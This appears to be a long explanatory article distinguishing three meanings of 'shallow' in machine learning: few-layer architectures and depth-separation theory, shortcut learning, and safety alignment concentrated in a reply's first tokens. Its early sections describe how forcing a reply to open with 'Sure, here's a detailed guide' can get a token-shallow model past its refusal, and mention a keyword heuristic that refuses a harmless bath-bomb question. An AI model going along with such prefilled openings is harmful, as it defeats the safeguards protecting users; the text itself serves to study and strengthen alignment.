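# Three meanings of "shallow" in machine learning: few layers, surface heuristics, and safety limited to the first output tokens

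## Three properties that are called shallow

"Shallow" has three technical uses in machine learning. It can describe a neural network with few layers, a learned rule that relies on superficial features of the input, or safety training that changes little in a language model's replies beyond their first few words. These are properties of different things (an architecture, a decision rule, and a pattern of change along a stretch of text), but "this model's safety is shallow" could refer to any of them.

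Someone who calls a chatbot's safety shallow could mean one of three things, even if the chatbot declines to explain how to build a bomb. The first is that the network has too few layers to distinguish dangerous requests from innocent ones. The second is that the chatbot reacts to the word "bomb", which appeared mostly in harmful requests during training, so it refuses a question about bath bombs and answers a dangerous question that avoids the word. The third is that the refusal depends on its opening words. The chatbot normally starts with "I cannot", but if a user can make the reply start with "Sure, here's a detailed guide", the chatbot goes on to write the guide. The repair would be more layers in the first case, different training examples in the second, and safety training that covers more of the reply in the third.

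### Layers, training and tokens

In a standard neural network, input units represent things like pixels or words, one or more hidden layers of units transform those values, and output units give the answer. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) explains this arrangement for non-specialists. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In symbols, a layer turns a list of numbers h into σ(Wh + b), where W holds the weights, b holds constants and σ is the nonlinear function. Layer depth is the number of successive layers an input passes through in one pass, and width is the number of units in a layer. By Marcus's count, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012 had nine layers, 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable parameters.

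Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss function L, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Back-propagation computes how L would respond to a small change in each weight. Gradient descent then moves every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers L: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. After many such steps over many examples, the network usually gives the right outputs on its training data. The designer normally chooses the number of layers, and these steps do not change it.

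A language model is a network that reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic task is next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. To produce a reply, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it: π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) and so on. Each token requires a complete pass through the network, so a model with a hundred layers runs all of them to produce "I" and again to produce "cannot". Depth in the network and position in the reply are separate quantities, and confusing them causes much of the misunderstanding about the word "shallow".

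A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. It continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. When asked a factual question, the original GPT-3 often repeated the question or produced variations on it, according to Millière's *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025). Developers then train the base model on example conversations and on people's preferences between replies to produce an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. One common method uses a second network, the reward model. People compare pairs of replies, the reward model learns to give higher scores to the replies they prefer, and the language model then learns to write replies that score well. In this setting, researchers call the language model the policy, a general term for whatever chooses the actions.

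### What each property belongs to

A surface heuristic, or statistical shortcut, is a learned rule that uses an easy feature correlated with the right answer in training. It fails where that correlation breaks. The core feature is the one that determines the right answer. Token-shallow alignment is safety training that changed the model's output distribution mainly at the first few tokens of the reply. Researchers detect it by computing the per-token KL divergence, which is zero at positions where two models give the next token the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ. A recovery example is a training text in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns to a refusal.

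| Sense | What is shallow | What can have the property | How to measure it | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-layer network | The architecture: its layer depth is small relative to what the task needs | Any layered network, whatever it outputs | Count the successive layers from input to output and compare with what the task requires | A design with more layers |
| Surface heuristic | The learned decision rule | Any trained predictor, including ones that are not neural networks | Test on inputs where the easy feature and the right answer come apart | Data without the correlation, or a training method or architecture that favours the core feature |
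| Token-shallow alignment | The change that safety training made to the output distribution | A model that writes replies token by token, compared with its base model | Per-token KL divergence; attacks that supply the start of a harmful reply | Safety training that acts on later tokens, for example with recovery examples |

Anyone with the network's design can count its layers. Identifying a surface heuristic takes more judgement, because a tester must first decide which feature ought to determine the answer. Measuring token-shallow alignment requires two models, because the term describes a difference between them.

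That difference can change a good deal with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how far an aligned model lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe reply, and reports that training in stages raised the average reduction at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request before committing to a decision, and the divergence between its trained and untrained versions peaks near the token that carries the decision, well after the start.

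Not every sense of "shallow" applies to every kind of model. The usual reward model reads a prompt and a finished reply and returns a single score, r. Training fits these scores to human comparisons through the formula P(y beats y′) = exp r(y) / (exp r(y) + exp r(y′)), where y and y′ are two replies to the same prompt. Because the model outputs a score rather than a sequence of tokens, the term "token-shallow" does not apply to it. It can still have few layers, and it can rely on surface heuristics, since length, formatting and even emojis can influence judgements of quality. The policy trained on its scores writes token by token, so it can be token-shallow.

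The input to a reward model does have positions, however, and one use of "shallow" refers to them. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a preference dataset after cutting each reply to its first 40%. Its accuracy on a standard benchmark was 76.35%, against 75.85% with full replies, but fell to 69.92% with only the first quarter. The half-point gain is weak evidence that cutting helps. The result does suggest that most of what distinguishes the preferred reply is in its first half, which is a property of the reward model's input data. Some reward models score each step of a solution, but they still produce no next-token distributions to compare.

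### Where the usages come from

In the architectural sense, "shallow" is the opposite of the "deep" in "deep learning". Marcus says that "deep" there refers to "a technical, architectural property", the large number of hidden layers where earlier networks had only one, and not to the concepts a network acquires. There is no agreed number of layers at which a network becomes deep. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a long review, quotes an overview that leaves open where shallow learning ends and deep learning begins, and only calls problems of depth greater than 10 "very deep". The review also checks a claim that a well-known article set the threshold at three hidden layers, and does not find that criterion in the article. It is more useful to ask whether a network has enough layers for a given task. Theorists have made that question precise with depth separations,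 which are proofs that some function needs few units at one depth and far more at a smaller one.

Marcus made his remark about architecture under the heading that deep learning "thus far is shallow", but there he used "shallow" to describe what networks had learned. A system that played the video game Breakout at a high level failed when experimenters moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. On a reading-comprehension test, inserting distractor sentences cut the average accuracy of sixteen models from 75% to 36%. His verdict on these 2018 systems does not carry over to current ones, but his distinction between having many layers and learning robust concepts does not depend on how good the systems are. Chang (2018), in *Concept-Oriented Deep Learning*, drew the same contrast using the term "surface learning", which in education research means memorising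 isolated facts. He thought machine deep learning was largely surface learning despite its many layers of features.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave this family of failures a common definition. They borrowed the notion of surface learning and grouped older labels such as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect" under the word "shortcut". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new examples drawn in the same way, but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy example, a three-layer network learns to tell stars from moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network does well on new images with the same layout but drops to random guessing when the layout changes, because it has learned location and ignored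 shape. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to the way the units connect rather than to the number of layers. A convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

The token sense is the newest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the phrase "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, after comparing base models with their aligned counterparts and finding the largest differences at the start of replies. The final version (Qi and colleagues, 2025) appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations. Other researchers had already seen the gap between base and aligned models shrink as a reply goes on, and the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis had proposed that alignment mostly changes the format in which a model interacts with users. Qi and colleagues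 connected the pattern to safety and to a list of known attacks. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) has since derived it mathematically from the gradients of standard training. Qi and colleagues also note that token depth may be only one dimension of safety depth, and mention whether safety survives later adaptation of the model as another.

### Passages that run the meanings together

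Published work sometimes switches between these senses. The clearest example is Wang (2025), *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, a preprint on why language models lose old skills when they learn new tasks. Wang first defines shallow alignment by token position, as alignment that is strong over roughly the first three to five output tokens and weak afterwards. Soon after, Wang describes repairing "the shallow alignment layer", meaning the network's output layer. Wang connects the two senses by claiming that the output layer controls alignment for the first few tokens. But a language model applies the same output layer at every position, so this layer has no special tie to the start of a reply.

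The research that Wang set out to extend also supports the opposite conclusion. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied drops in performance that leave the underlying knowledge intact. They traced the loss of task alignment largely to the bottom layers, which are nearest the input, and found that keeping those layers fixed raised task accuracy from 11% to 44% when a model learned tasks in sequence.

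Authors also call a layer shallow when it is near the input of a network with many layers. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) examines 26 layers and reports that "shallow layers" (0 to 6) barely separate safe from unsafe behaviour, while layers 15 to 23 separate them almost completely. Wang instead uses "deep" for the input end of the network, describing freezing the bottom layers as a way to protect "deep representations".

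"Shallow" is also used to mean concentrated in a small part of the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) starts from the token sense and cites two findings as extensions of it. One is that 50 attention heads (components that draw information from earlier tokens) mediate safety alignment in Llama models, and the other is that 5% of neurons account for over 90% of the causal effect. Because these components operate at every token, a model whose safety depended entirely on 50 heads could still begin to refuse late in a reply.

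"Shallow" is also used more loosely for training that changes a model's behaviour but not its underlying capabilities or knowledge. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, worry that safety training may stay "shallow and fragile" because it changes behaviour without much altering capabilities, and they cite Qi and colleagues in support. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls a similar idea the "shallow alignment hypothesis" but cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and does not establish that such training affects only style. This use is also separate from token position. If an attack extracts harmful instructions, the knowledge must have survived safety training, but it could survive just as well under training that acts on every token. Millière uses "shallow alignment" differently, to mean that models have dispositions to respond safely but cannot deliberate when norms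 such as helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. His use is closest to the surface heuristic because it concerns how a model decides, though he does not trace the failure to one easy feature.

The word "shortcut" also has two uses. When Qi and colleagues write that safety alignment "can take shortcuts", they mean that training can meet its objective in an easy way, by making the model more likely to open with a refusal. Geirhos and colleagues use the word for a rule that the trained model applies to its inputs. The first can occur without the second, since a model might recognise harmful requests by an excellent rule but act on the result only in its first few tokens.

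A model with shallow safety does not necessarily need more layers. Qi and colleagues extended the effect of safety training to later tokens in an existing model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, by fine-tuning it on recovery examples, without adding layers. For surface heuristics, the definitions alone don't determine whether more layers would help. A network with more layers might learn the core feature or the same easy rule, and finding out which requires experiments that vary the number of layers.

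## What a network with few layers cannot represent

A network has too few layers for a task when no setting of its weights computes the required function, or when it would have to be impractically wide to do so. The smallest example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network needs a hidden layer to compute it. Theorists usually count the output as a layer, so a "two-layer network" has one hidden layer of nonlinear units followed by a weighted sum.

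### Exclusive-or

A single linear threshold cannot compute XOR. With true encoded as +1 and false as −1, it computes a score s(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs true when the score is positive. For XOR, s(1, −1) and s(−1, 1) must be positive, while s(1, 1) and s(−1, −1) must not be. But the weights cancel when we add the scores in either pair, so both sums equal 2b. Since 2b cannot be both positive and not positive, no choice of weights works, and more training data would not help.

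A two-layer network can do it with four rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs σ(z) = max(0, z):

f(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂ − x₁) − σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(−x₁ − x₂)

| x₁ | x₂ | σ(x₁ − x₂) | σ(x₂ − x₁) | σ(x₁ + x₂) | σ(−x₁ − x₂) | f | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | false |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | true |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | true |
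| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | false |

Each unit responds to one of the four cases, and the output layer adds or subtracts its response. The first two units would be enough, since their responses sum to 2 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match.

Extending XOR to more inputs does not require more layers. The parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of its d inputs are on, and *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) gives a two-layer network that computes it with d + 1 hidden units. Each hidden unit detects whether at least a certain number of inputs are on, and the output layer alternately adds and subtracts the results. Intuitions from logic circuits can mislead here, because circuits built from simple logic gates cannot compute parity with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates.

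A network with two layers can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if its hidden layer is wide enough. Saying that a network with few layers "cannot represent" a function therefore means that it would need far more units than a network with more layers.

### The sawtooth

The clearest case of this is a function of a single input. The tent map T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. On that range it takes two ReLUs:

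T(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½)

Applying T to its own output produces two tents. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) falls from 1 to 0, and T(T(x)) traces a second tent. Each further application doubles the number of tents. Applying T k times gives a sawtooth with 2ᵏ straight pieces, and the network that computes it has k hidden layers of two units each.

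In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit contributes a function of x with at most one bend, and adding these functions creates no new bends. The output of a network with m units therefore has at most m bends and m + 1 straight pieces. For k = 10, the sawtooth has 1,024 pieces, so a single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units, while ten hidden layers need 20 in total. For k = 20, a single hidden layer needs at least 1,048,575 units, while twenty hidden layers need 40.

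Much of the saving in units comes from the first few added layers. Two hidden layers of 32 units, each layer computing five applications of T, produce the 1,024-piece sawtooth with 64 units. Five hidden layers of four units need 20, the same number as ten layers of two. In general, *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) explains in its proof that adding w functions with p pieces each gives at most wp pieces, and that a ReLU can at most double the number. A network with ℓ hidden layers of width w therefore has at most (2w)^ℓ pieces, a bound that grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with width.

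A network with too few pieces cannot approximate the sawtooth well either. For k = 10, the sawtooth crosses the height ½ once on every piece, so it alternates between above and below ½ over 1,025 intervals. A single hidden layer of 100 units gives at most 101 pieces and therefore at most 101 crossings, so the network stays on one side of ½ throughout at least 924 of the intervals. Because the sawtooth changes sides from each interval to the next, the network is on the wrong side throughout at least 411 of them, or about 40% of the line. Within an interval the sawtooth is ¼ away from ½ on average, so the network's average error is at least 0.1 on a function that ranges from 0 to 1. A constant output of ½, which requires no hidden units, would have an average error of 0.25.

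Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) uses this construction to build classification problems on which a few-layer network errs on at least a sixth of the examples unless it has exponentially many units, while a deep network with two units per layer makes no errors. His *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) proves that, for every k, a network with about k³ layers and a constant number of units per layer can exactly compute some functions that a network with about k layers needs on the order of 2ᵏ units to approximate. The deep network also has few distinct weights, because it applies the same tent function repeatedly.

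The advantage of depth on the sawtooth depends on steep slopes. For k = 10, the sawtooth rises and falls with a slope of 1,024, so changing the input by a thousandth can take the output from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that if the tent's peak is no higher than ½, composing the tent with itself shrinks the function and adds no teeth, because the second application uses only the tent's rising side. The paper also proves that the advantage of depth on the sawtooth disappears if networks are compared by a suitable norm of their weights instead of their number of units. The number of units still matters to someone who cares about memory or computing time, but the sawtooth is weak evidence that smoother functions need many layers.

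### Two layers against three

The sawtooth example compares networks with few layers to networks whose number of layers grows with k. Eldan and Shamir proved that a single extra layer can also make an exponential difference in the width needed to approximate a function of many inputs. Their function is approximately radial, meaning that it depends almost entirely on the distance ‖x‖ of the input x = (x₁, …, x_d) from the origin, and it oscillates as that distance grows. In a three-layer network, the first hidden layer can approximate each xᵢ², and the second can approximate a one-variable function of their sum, ‖x‖². A width on the order of d^(19/4) is enough. A two-layer network has a mean squared error above a fixed constant unless its width is exponential in d.

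Each hidden unit in a two-layer network responds to one weighted sum of the inputs, so its output varies along only one direction. The proof uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves with different directions and frequencies. A unit's waves all lie along one line, and weighting by the input distribution thickens that line into a tube. A radial function has waves in every direction. Far from the origin, the tubes of w units cover only about a fraction w·e^(−d) of the directions in d dimensions, so covering them all takes a number of units exponential in d.

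This theorem places no limit on the weights and holds for nearly every activation function in use. Its main restriction is its special input distribution, which spreads over all of space. *Depth Separation for Neural Networks* (Daniely, 2017) gives a simpler proof with more ordinary inputs, pairs of points x and x′ drawn uniformly from a sphere. The example function is sin(πd³⟨x, x′⟩), where ⟨x, x′⟩ is the inner product of the two points. Two-layer networks with weights of at most 2ᵈ need 2^Ω(d log d) units, which is more than exponential in d, to bring the error below a small constant. Three-layer networks can achieve an error of at most ε with a width on the order of d⁵/ε.

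Both functions oscillate faster as d grows, so the difficulty could come from the number of inputs or from the oscillation. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Eldan and Shamir, 2019) showed that oscillation matters a great deal. For any fixed accuracy, two layers with a width polynomial in d can approximate a radial function on the unit ball if its slope stays below a limit that doesn't depend on d. The polynomial's degree rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks, so the width is still very large when d is large and the accuracy must be high.

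That left open whether any gently varying function that is not radial is hard for a two-layer network to approximate. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in a later paper also called *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, found one that encodes a Boolean function (whether two lists of bits both have a one at an odd number of positions) at points inside the unit ball. A three-layer network of polynomial size can approximate it to any accuracy, but a two-layer network needs exponential width or exponentially large weights to get the error below 0.05. The input distribution is again unusual, with most of its probability close to a discrete set of exponentially many points. It has to be far from uniform, because earlier work showed that a two-layer network of polynomial width can approximate any gently varying function to a fixed accuracy when inputs are uniform in a cube.

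The table puts these results on a common scale. Its last column gives the accuracy at which a two-layer network must be exponentially large, once the function has a bounded slope and the inputs lie mostly within the unit ball.

| Result | Hard function | Inputs | Limit on the two-layer network's weights | Accuracy at which two layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | Radial, oscillating | Special distribution over all of space | None | About d⁻⁵ |
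| Daniely | Sine of an inner product | Uniform on pairs of points on a sphere | 2ᵈ | About d⁻³ |
| Safran and colleagues (2024) | Encoded Boolean function, gently varying | Clustered near exponentially many points | Exponential in d | A constant |

With a thousand inputs, d⁻³ is one part in a billion, and few applications need that accuracy. The 2024 result is therefore the most relevant to practice, although its inputs are artificial. No one has yet proved or disproved a similar theorem for inputs in a bounded region when the weights can be arbitrarily large.

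### Why theorists have not separated greater depths

If a third layer can save exponentially many units, a fourth or a tenth might too. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) reports that nobody had yet proved such a saving for any fixed number of layers above two. Telgarsky's theorem does not prove it, because his deep networks gain layers as the problem grows.

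Vardi and Shamir also explained the lack of progress by comparing neural networks with threshold circuits, which are networks of units that take binary inputs and output 0 or 1. Under mild assumptions, a proof that some larger fixed number of layers is more powerful than k layers, for k of at least 4, would yield a similar separation for threshold circuits starting from k − 2 layers. Computer scientists have tried for decades to prove such separations. The usual methods will probably fail for circuits of four or more layers, because a proof that used them would contradict a widely held conjecture about pseudorandom functions.

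This barrier does not apply to separating three layers from a larger fixed number, but that separation needs new examples. Earlier proofs on continuous inputs used hard functions that depend on a single coordinate or on the distance from the origin, or that can be reduced to such a function. Vardi and Shamir show that for functions of those two kinds, networks with any fixed number of layers above three have no advantage over three-layer networks, ignoring polynomial differences in size.

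The missing proofs are not evidence that further layers are useless. For each number of layers D, Bresler and Nagaraj (2020) define a class of functions for which, as network size grows, networks with fewer than D layers have a strictly worse approximation rate than networks with D layers. Each added layer therefore gives a measurable advantage, though not an exponential one.

### What training can find

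All of these theorems concern the best possible weights, which gradient descent may never reach. As Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, approximation theory describes what a network can represent before training is considered.

In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) proved that a network with few layers sometimes cannot represent what a deep network of similar size can. They used the Cantor set, a fractal made by repeatedly removing the middle part of every remaining interval. After n rounds, points in the remaining intervals are positive examples and points in the removed gaps are negative. A deep network can classify them with few units by folding the intervals on top of one another, much as the tent map does.

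The difficulty of training depends on where the negative examples lie. If they are all in the tiny gaps removed in the last round, a randomly initialised network almost certainly has no bends inside the small intervals that contain both positive and negative examples. It is linear on each of these intervals, the gradient over the whole distribution is zero, and training has no direction in which to improve. For any width of at least 10 and any sufficiently large number of layers t, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz give a distribution with three properties:

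- A network with t layers and width 10 classifies it perfectly.
- A network with one hidden layer needs at least 2^(t−1) units to do so.
- Gradient training of a t-layer network, from their random initialisation, almost always ends with an error of ½, which is no better than guessing.

The experiments used a two-dimensional Cantor set with five levels, 50,000 training examples and a million training steps. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels, networks with more layers did better, and a wide five-layer network reached almost zero error. Accuracy dropped sharply as the negative examples moved to the finest level. This drop did not occur on the Sierpinski triangle, one of the other fractals tested, when the networks were wide enough.

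Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that the pattern is general: if few-layer networks can do no better than chance on a task, gradient training will fail on deep ones too. The sawtooth for large k is such a task, because few-layer networks of reasonable size cannot beat guessing on it by any useful margin. If the conjecture is right, extra layers would help most in practice on tasks where a few-layer network already partly succeeds, rather than on the functions that give the most dramatic depth separations. A network's failure to learn a task also doesn't prove that it has too few layers, because training may miss weights that would work. This can happen even on XOR if the data contains a misleading feature.

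### When a reward model or policy has too few layers

A reward model with no hidden layer can be unable to favour both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Suppose it receives two features: x₁ is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and x₂ is +1 for a refusal and −1 for a helpful answer. The intended reward is high when the two features match, which is XOR with the outputs reversed. With a linear reward r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, the reward for refusing is 2w₂ higher than the reward for answering, whatever the request is. A policy that maximises this reward will therefore refuse everything if w₂ is positive and nothing if w₂ is negative. A model with one hidden layer can represent the intended reward, because reversing the sign of the four-unit network above produces it.

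A single ReLU can check whether a reply meets all of n yes-or-no conditions by adding them up and subtracting n − 1. If the reward is instead the product of n graded scores, one hidden layer may be a poor choice. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017) proved in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* that, for natural classes of polynomials in n variables, the number of units needed grows exponentially with n in a network with one hidden layer, but only linearly in deep networks. They estimate that the number of layers needed in practice grows only with the logarithm of n. This fits the case of a product, since a network can multiply the scores in pairs and then multiply the results in pairs, so eight scores take three rounds.

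A reward that judges a reply by its worst part falls between these cases. It requires taking a minimum, which is a maximum with the signs reversed. According to *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?* (2023), three layers can approximate the maximum of d numbers with a width on the order of d², and five layers can do it with a width on the order of d^(4/3). For a hundred parts, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 units per layer against about 460. The extra layers reduce the width needed, but three are enough to approximate the reward.

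The number of layers matters most when the intended reward or behaviour requires a long series of operations, each acting on the result of the one before. A small control policy could plausibly have too few layers for this. A lack of layers is less likely to explain failures of a reward model built from a large language model, which already has dozens. These theorems don't establish how many layers a practical reward model needs, because they deal with much simpler inputs and functions.

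### Policies with up to 1,024 layers

Experiments provide good evidence that some policies for simulated robots benefit from many more layers than the usual two to five. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained policies with up to 64 layers on ten tasks, and used even more layers on some of the hardest. In these tasks, a robot arm moves objects, or a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid moves to a commanded position, sometimes through a maze.

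Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, uses no demonstrations and no hand-designed reward for progress. The agent explores, and a critic learns to distinguish the states the agent later reached from a given state and action from states taken from other attempts. One of the critic's two networks turns a state and action into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a goal, and the distance between the two lists gives the critic's score. The policy, or actor, learns to choose actions that the critic scores as likely to lead to the goal. Wang and colleagues deepened the actor and both critic networks together.

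Performance is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal. These are six of the ten tasks:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Performance improved on every task, by factors of 1.8 to 1,051. The absolute numbers are a better guide than these factors. In Humanoid Big Maze, which had the largest factor, the four-layer agent almost never reached the goal, and the 64-layer agent still spent only 6% of its time at the goal. Performance often jumped at a particular number of layers, such as 8 in Ant Big Maze and 64 in Humanoid U-Maze. A four-layer humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target, a 16-layer one walked upright, and a 256-layer one learned to vault over the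 maze wall. Results in Humanoid U-Maze continued to improve up to 1,024 layers, although only the critic was that deep. The actor stayed at 512 layers because training became unstable when it had 1,024.

Extra parameters do not explain the gains from depth. In the three environments where Wang and colleagues compared depth with width, networks with eight layers of width 256 beat four-layer networks of every width they tried, up to 2,048. By their count, even a 32-layer network of width 256 has about 2 million parameters, while a four-layer network of width 2,048 has about 35 million.

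A deeper agent might also do better because it explores more and so collects better data. To separate data collection from learning, Wang and colleagues had one network collect all the experience while a deep network and a four-layer network both learned from it. With a deep collector, the deep learner did much better than the four-layer one in all three environments. With a four-layer collector, both did badly. So more layers helped the agent learn from good data but could not make up for poor data. Wang and colleagues attribute the deep learner's advantage to "expressivity". The results also fit a weaker explanation, that the four-layer network could represent a good policy but training did not find it.

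In one maze, the ant must first move away from its goal to get around a wall. The four-layer critic seemed to ignore the wall and score positions by their straight-line distance to the goal, while the 64-layer critic gave high scores along the route through the maze. Straight-line distance is a simple feature that often correlates with the distance the ant must travel, so the four-layer critic's rule looks like a surface heuristic that adding layers removed.

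More layers also helped agents reach unfamiliar goals. After training only on starts and goals at most three units apart, four-layer agents reached only the easiest test goal, four units away, while 64-layer agents sometimes reached the hardest, about six units away.

The benefit of extra layers depended heavily on the training method. Three standard algorithms that learn by estimating future reward gained nothing from more than four layers, and some got worse. When agents learned from a fixed dataset without exploring, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments and slightly improved it in the third. The gains from depth also required residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside the network on a stable scale.

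Deeper networks took much longer to train. Training on the Humanoid task took about 1.5 hours with four layers and 11 hours with 64. In separate runs on Humanoid U-Maze, training took 3 hours with four layers and 134 hours with 1,024 layers. On the two humanoid mazes, the 64-layer agents did not outperform the strongest of the standard algorithms, which used networks of ordinary size and trained in under nine hours.

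## How training settles on surface heuristics

A network with enough layers and units to represent the right rule may still learn a surface heuristic. Training adjusts the network to make correct answers on the training data more likely, and an easy rule can give most of those answers before the network has learned the right but harder rule.

Whether a rule counts as a heuristic depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a classifier that should tell landbirds from waterbirds but relies on the background, since waterbirds usually appear in front of water. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the core feature and relying on the bird would be the shortcut. Some misleading correlations exist in the world, like the one between waterbirds and water, while others come from how people collect data, such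 as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures.

### Why ordinary test data cannot reveal a heuristic

Developers usually shuffle their data and set part of it aside for testing, so the test examples contain the same correlations as the training examples. A rule that relies on those correlations therefore passes the test. In the star and moon images of Geirhos and colleagues, at least three rules work on both sets: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, which differs because the moons are smaller than the stars. Randomising the objects' size would expose the pixel-counting rule, and randomising their location would expose the location rule.

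A larger test set of the same kind does not help. If two rules give different answers on a fraction λ of the data, their expected accuracies differ by at most λ, however large the test set. If λ is zero, no test on such data can separate them. An overfitted rule also works on the training examples, but unlike a heuristic, it fails on new examples of the same kind, so an ordinary test catches it.

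Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

To detect a heuristic, a tester needs examples on which the easy feature and the right answer disagree. Accuracy may fall on these examples simply because they are harder, so the tester also has to check whether the model tends to give the answer that the heuristic would give. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) plants a signal that agrees with the answer during training, then breaks the link at test time. It reports a "shortcut rate", the fraction of test examples on which the model predicts what the signal indicates. Models that wrote out their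 reasoning often still followed the signal. In one version, the signal was whether the final answer appeared at an even or odd position in the written reasoning. Tests of this kind only find heuristics that someone already suspects, and few testers would think to check this one.

Another way to test for surface heuristics is to remove the information needed to reason to the answer. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models questions from existing logic benchmarks without the premises. Accuracy was still 52.1% on LogiQA 2.0, where guessing would give 25%, and 40.0% on FOLIO, where guessing would give 33.3%. These results show that a model could do fairly well without reasoning from the premises, but not that it ignores the premises when they are included.

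### A network that could learn XOR and learns something easier

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a theorem about how training arrives at a heuristic. Each example has d inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or of the first two inputs, y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The third input, x₃, is the shortcut, and it equals the label with probability 1 − λ, where λ is less than ½. The other d − 3 inputs are random noise.

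The network has two layers of weights and many more hidden units than the four that suffice for XOR, so it can represent the core rule exactly. The data contain no errors that would lower this rule's measured accuracy. Any reliance on x₃ therefore comes from training.

Take λ = 0.1 and compare the XOR rule with a rule that outputs x₃ and ignores everything else. Out of 1,000 typical examples:

| Group | Examples | XOR rule correct | x₃ rule correct |
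|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: x₃ equals the label | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Minority: x₃ is the opposite of the label | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |

The x₃ rule is 90% accurate on average and 0% accurate on the minority. On a test set with equal numbers from both groups, it would get 50%, the same as guessing. If λ were 0.01, its average accuracy would be 99% and its accuracy on the minority would still be 0%. A stronger correlation therefore makes the heuristic look better on ordinary test data.

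XOR can reach a lower loss than the x₃ rule. In natural-log units, the logistic loss starts at about 0.69, when the network's output is near zero. At λ = 0.1, the x₃ rule can lower it to about 0.33 at best, while XOR can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Training still doesn't find XOR, because of the order in which gradient descent learns the two features.

### Why the easy feature grows first

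LaBonte and Muthukumar write the network as f(x) = (1/p) Σ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x), where p is the number of hidden units, σ is the ReLU, wⱼ holds the input weights of unit j, and aⱼ is its output weight. All weights start small and random, and both layers train at the same time on fresh batches of examples.

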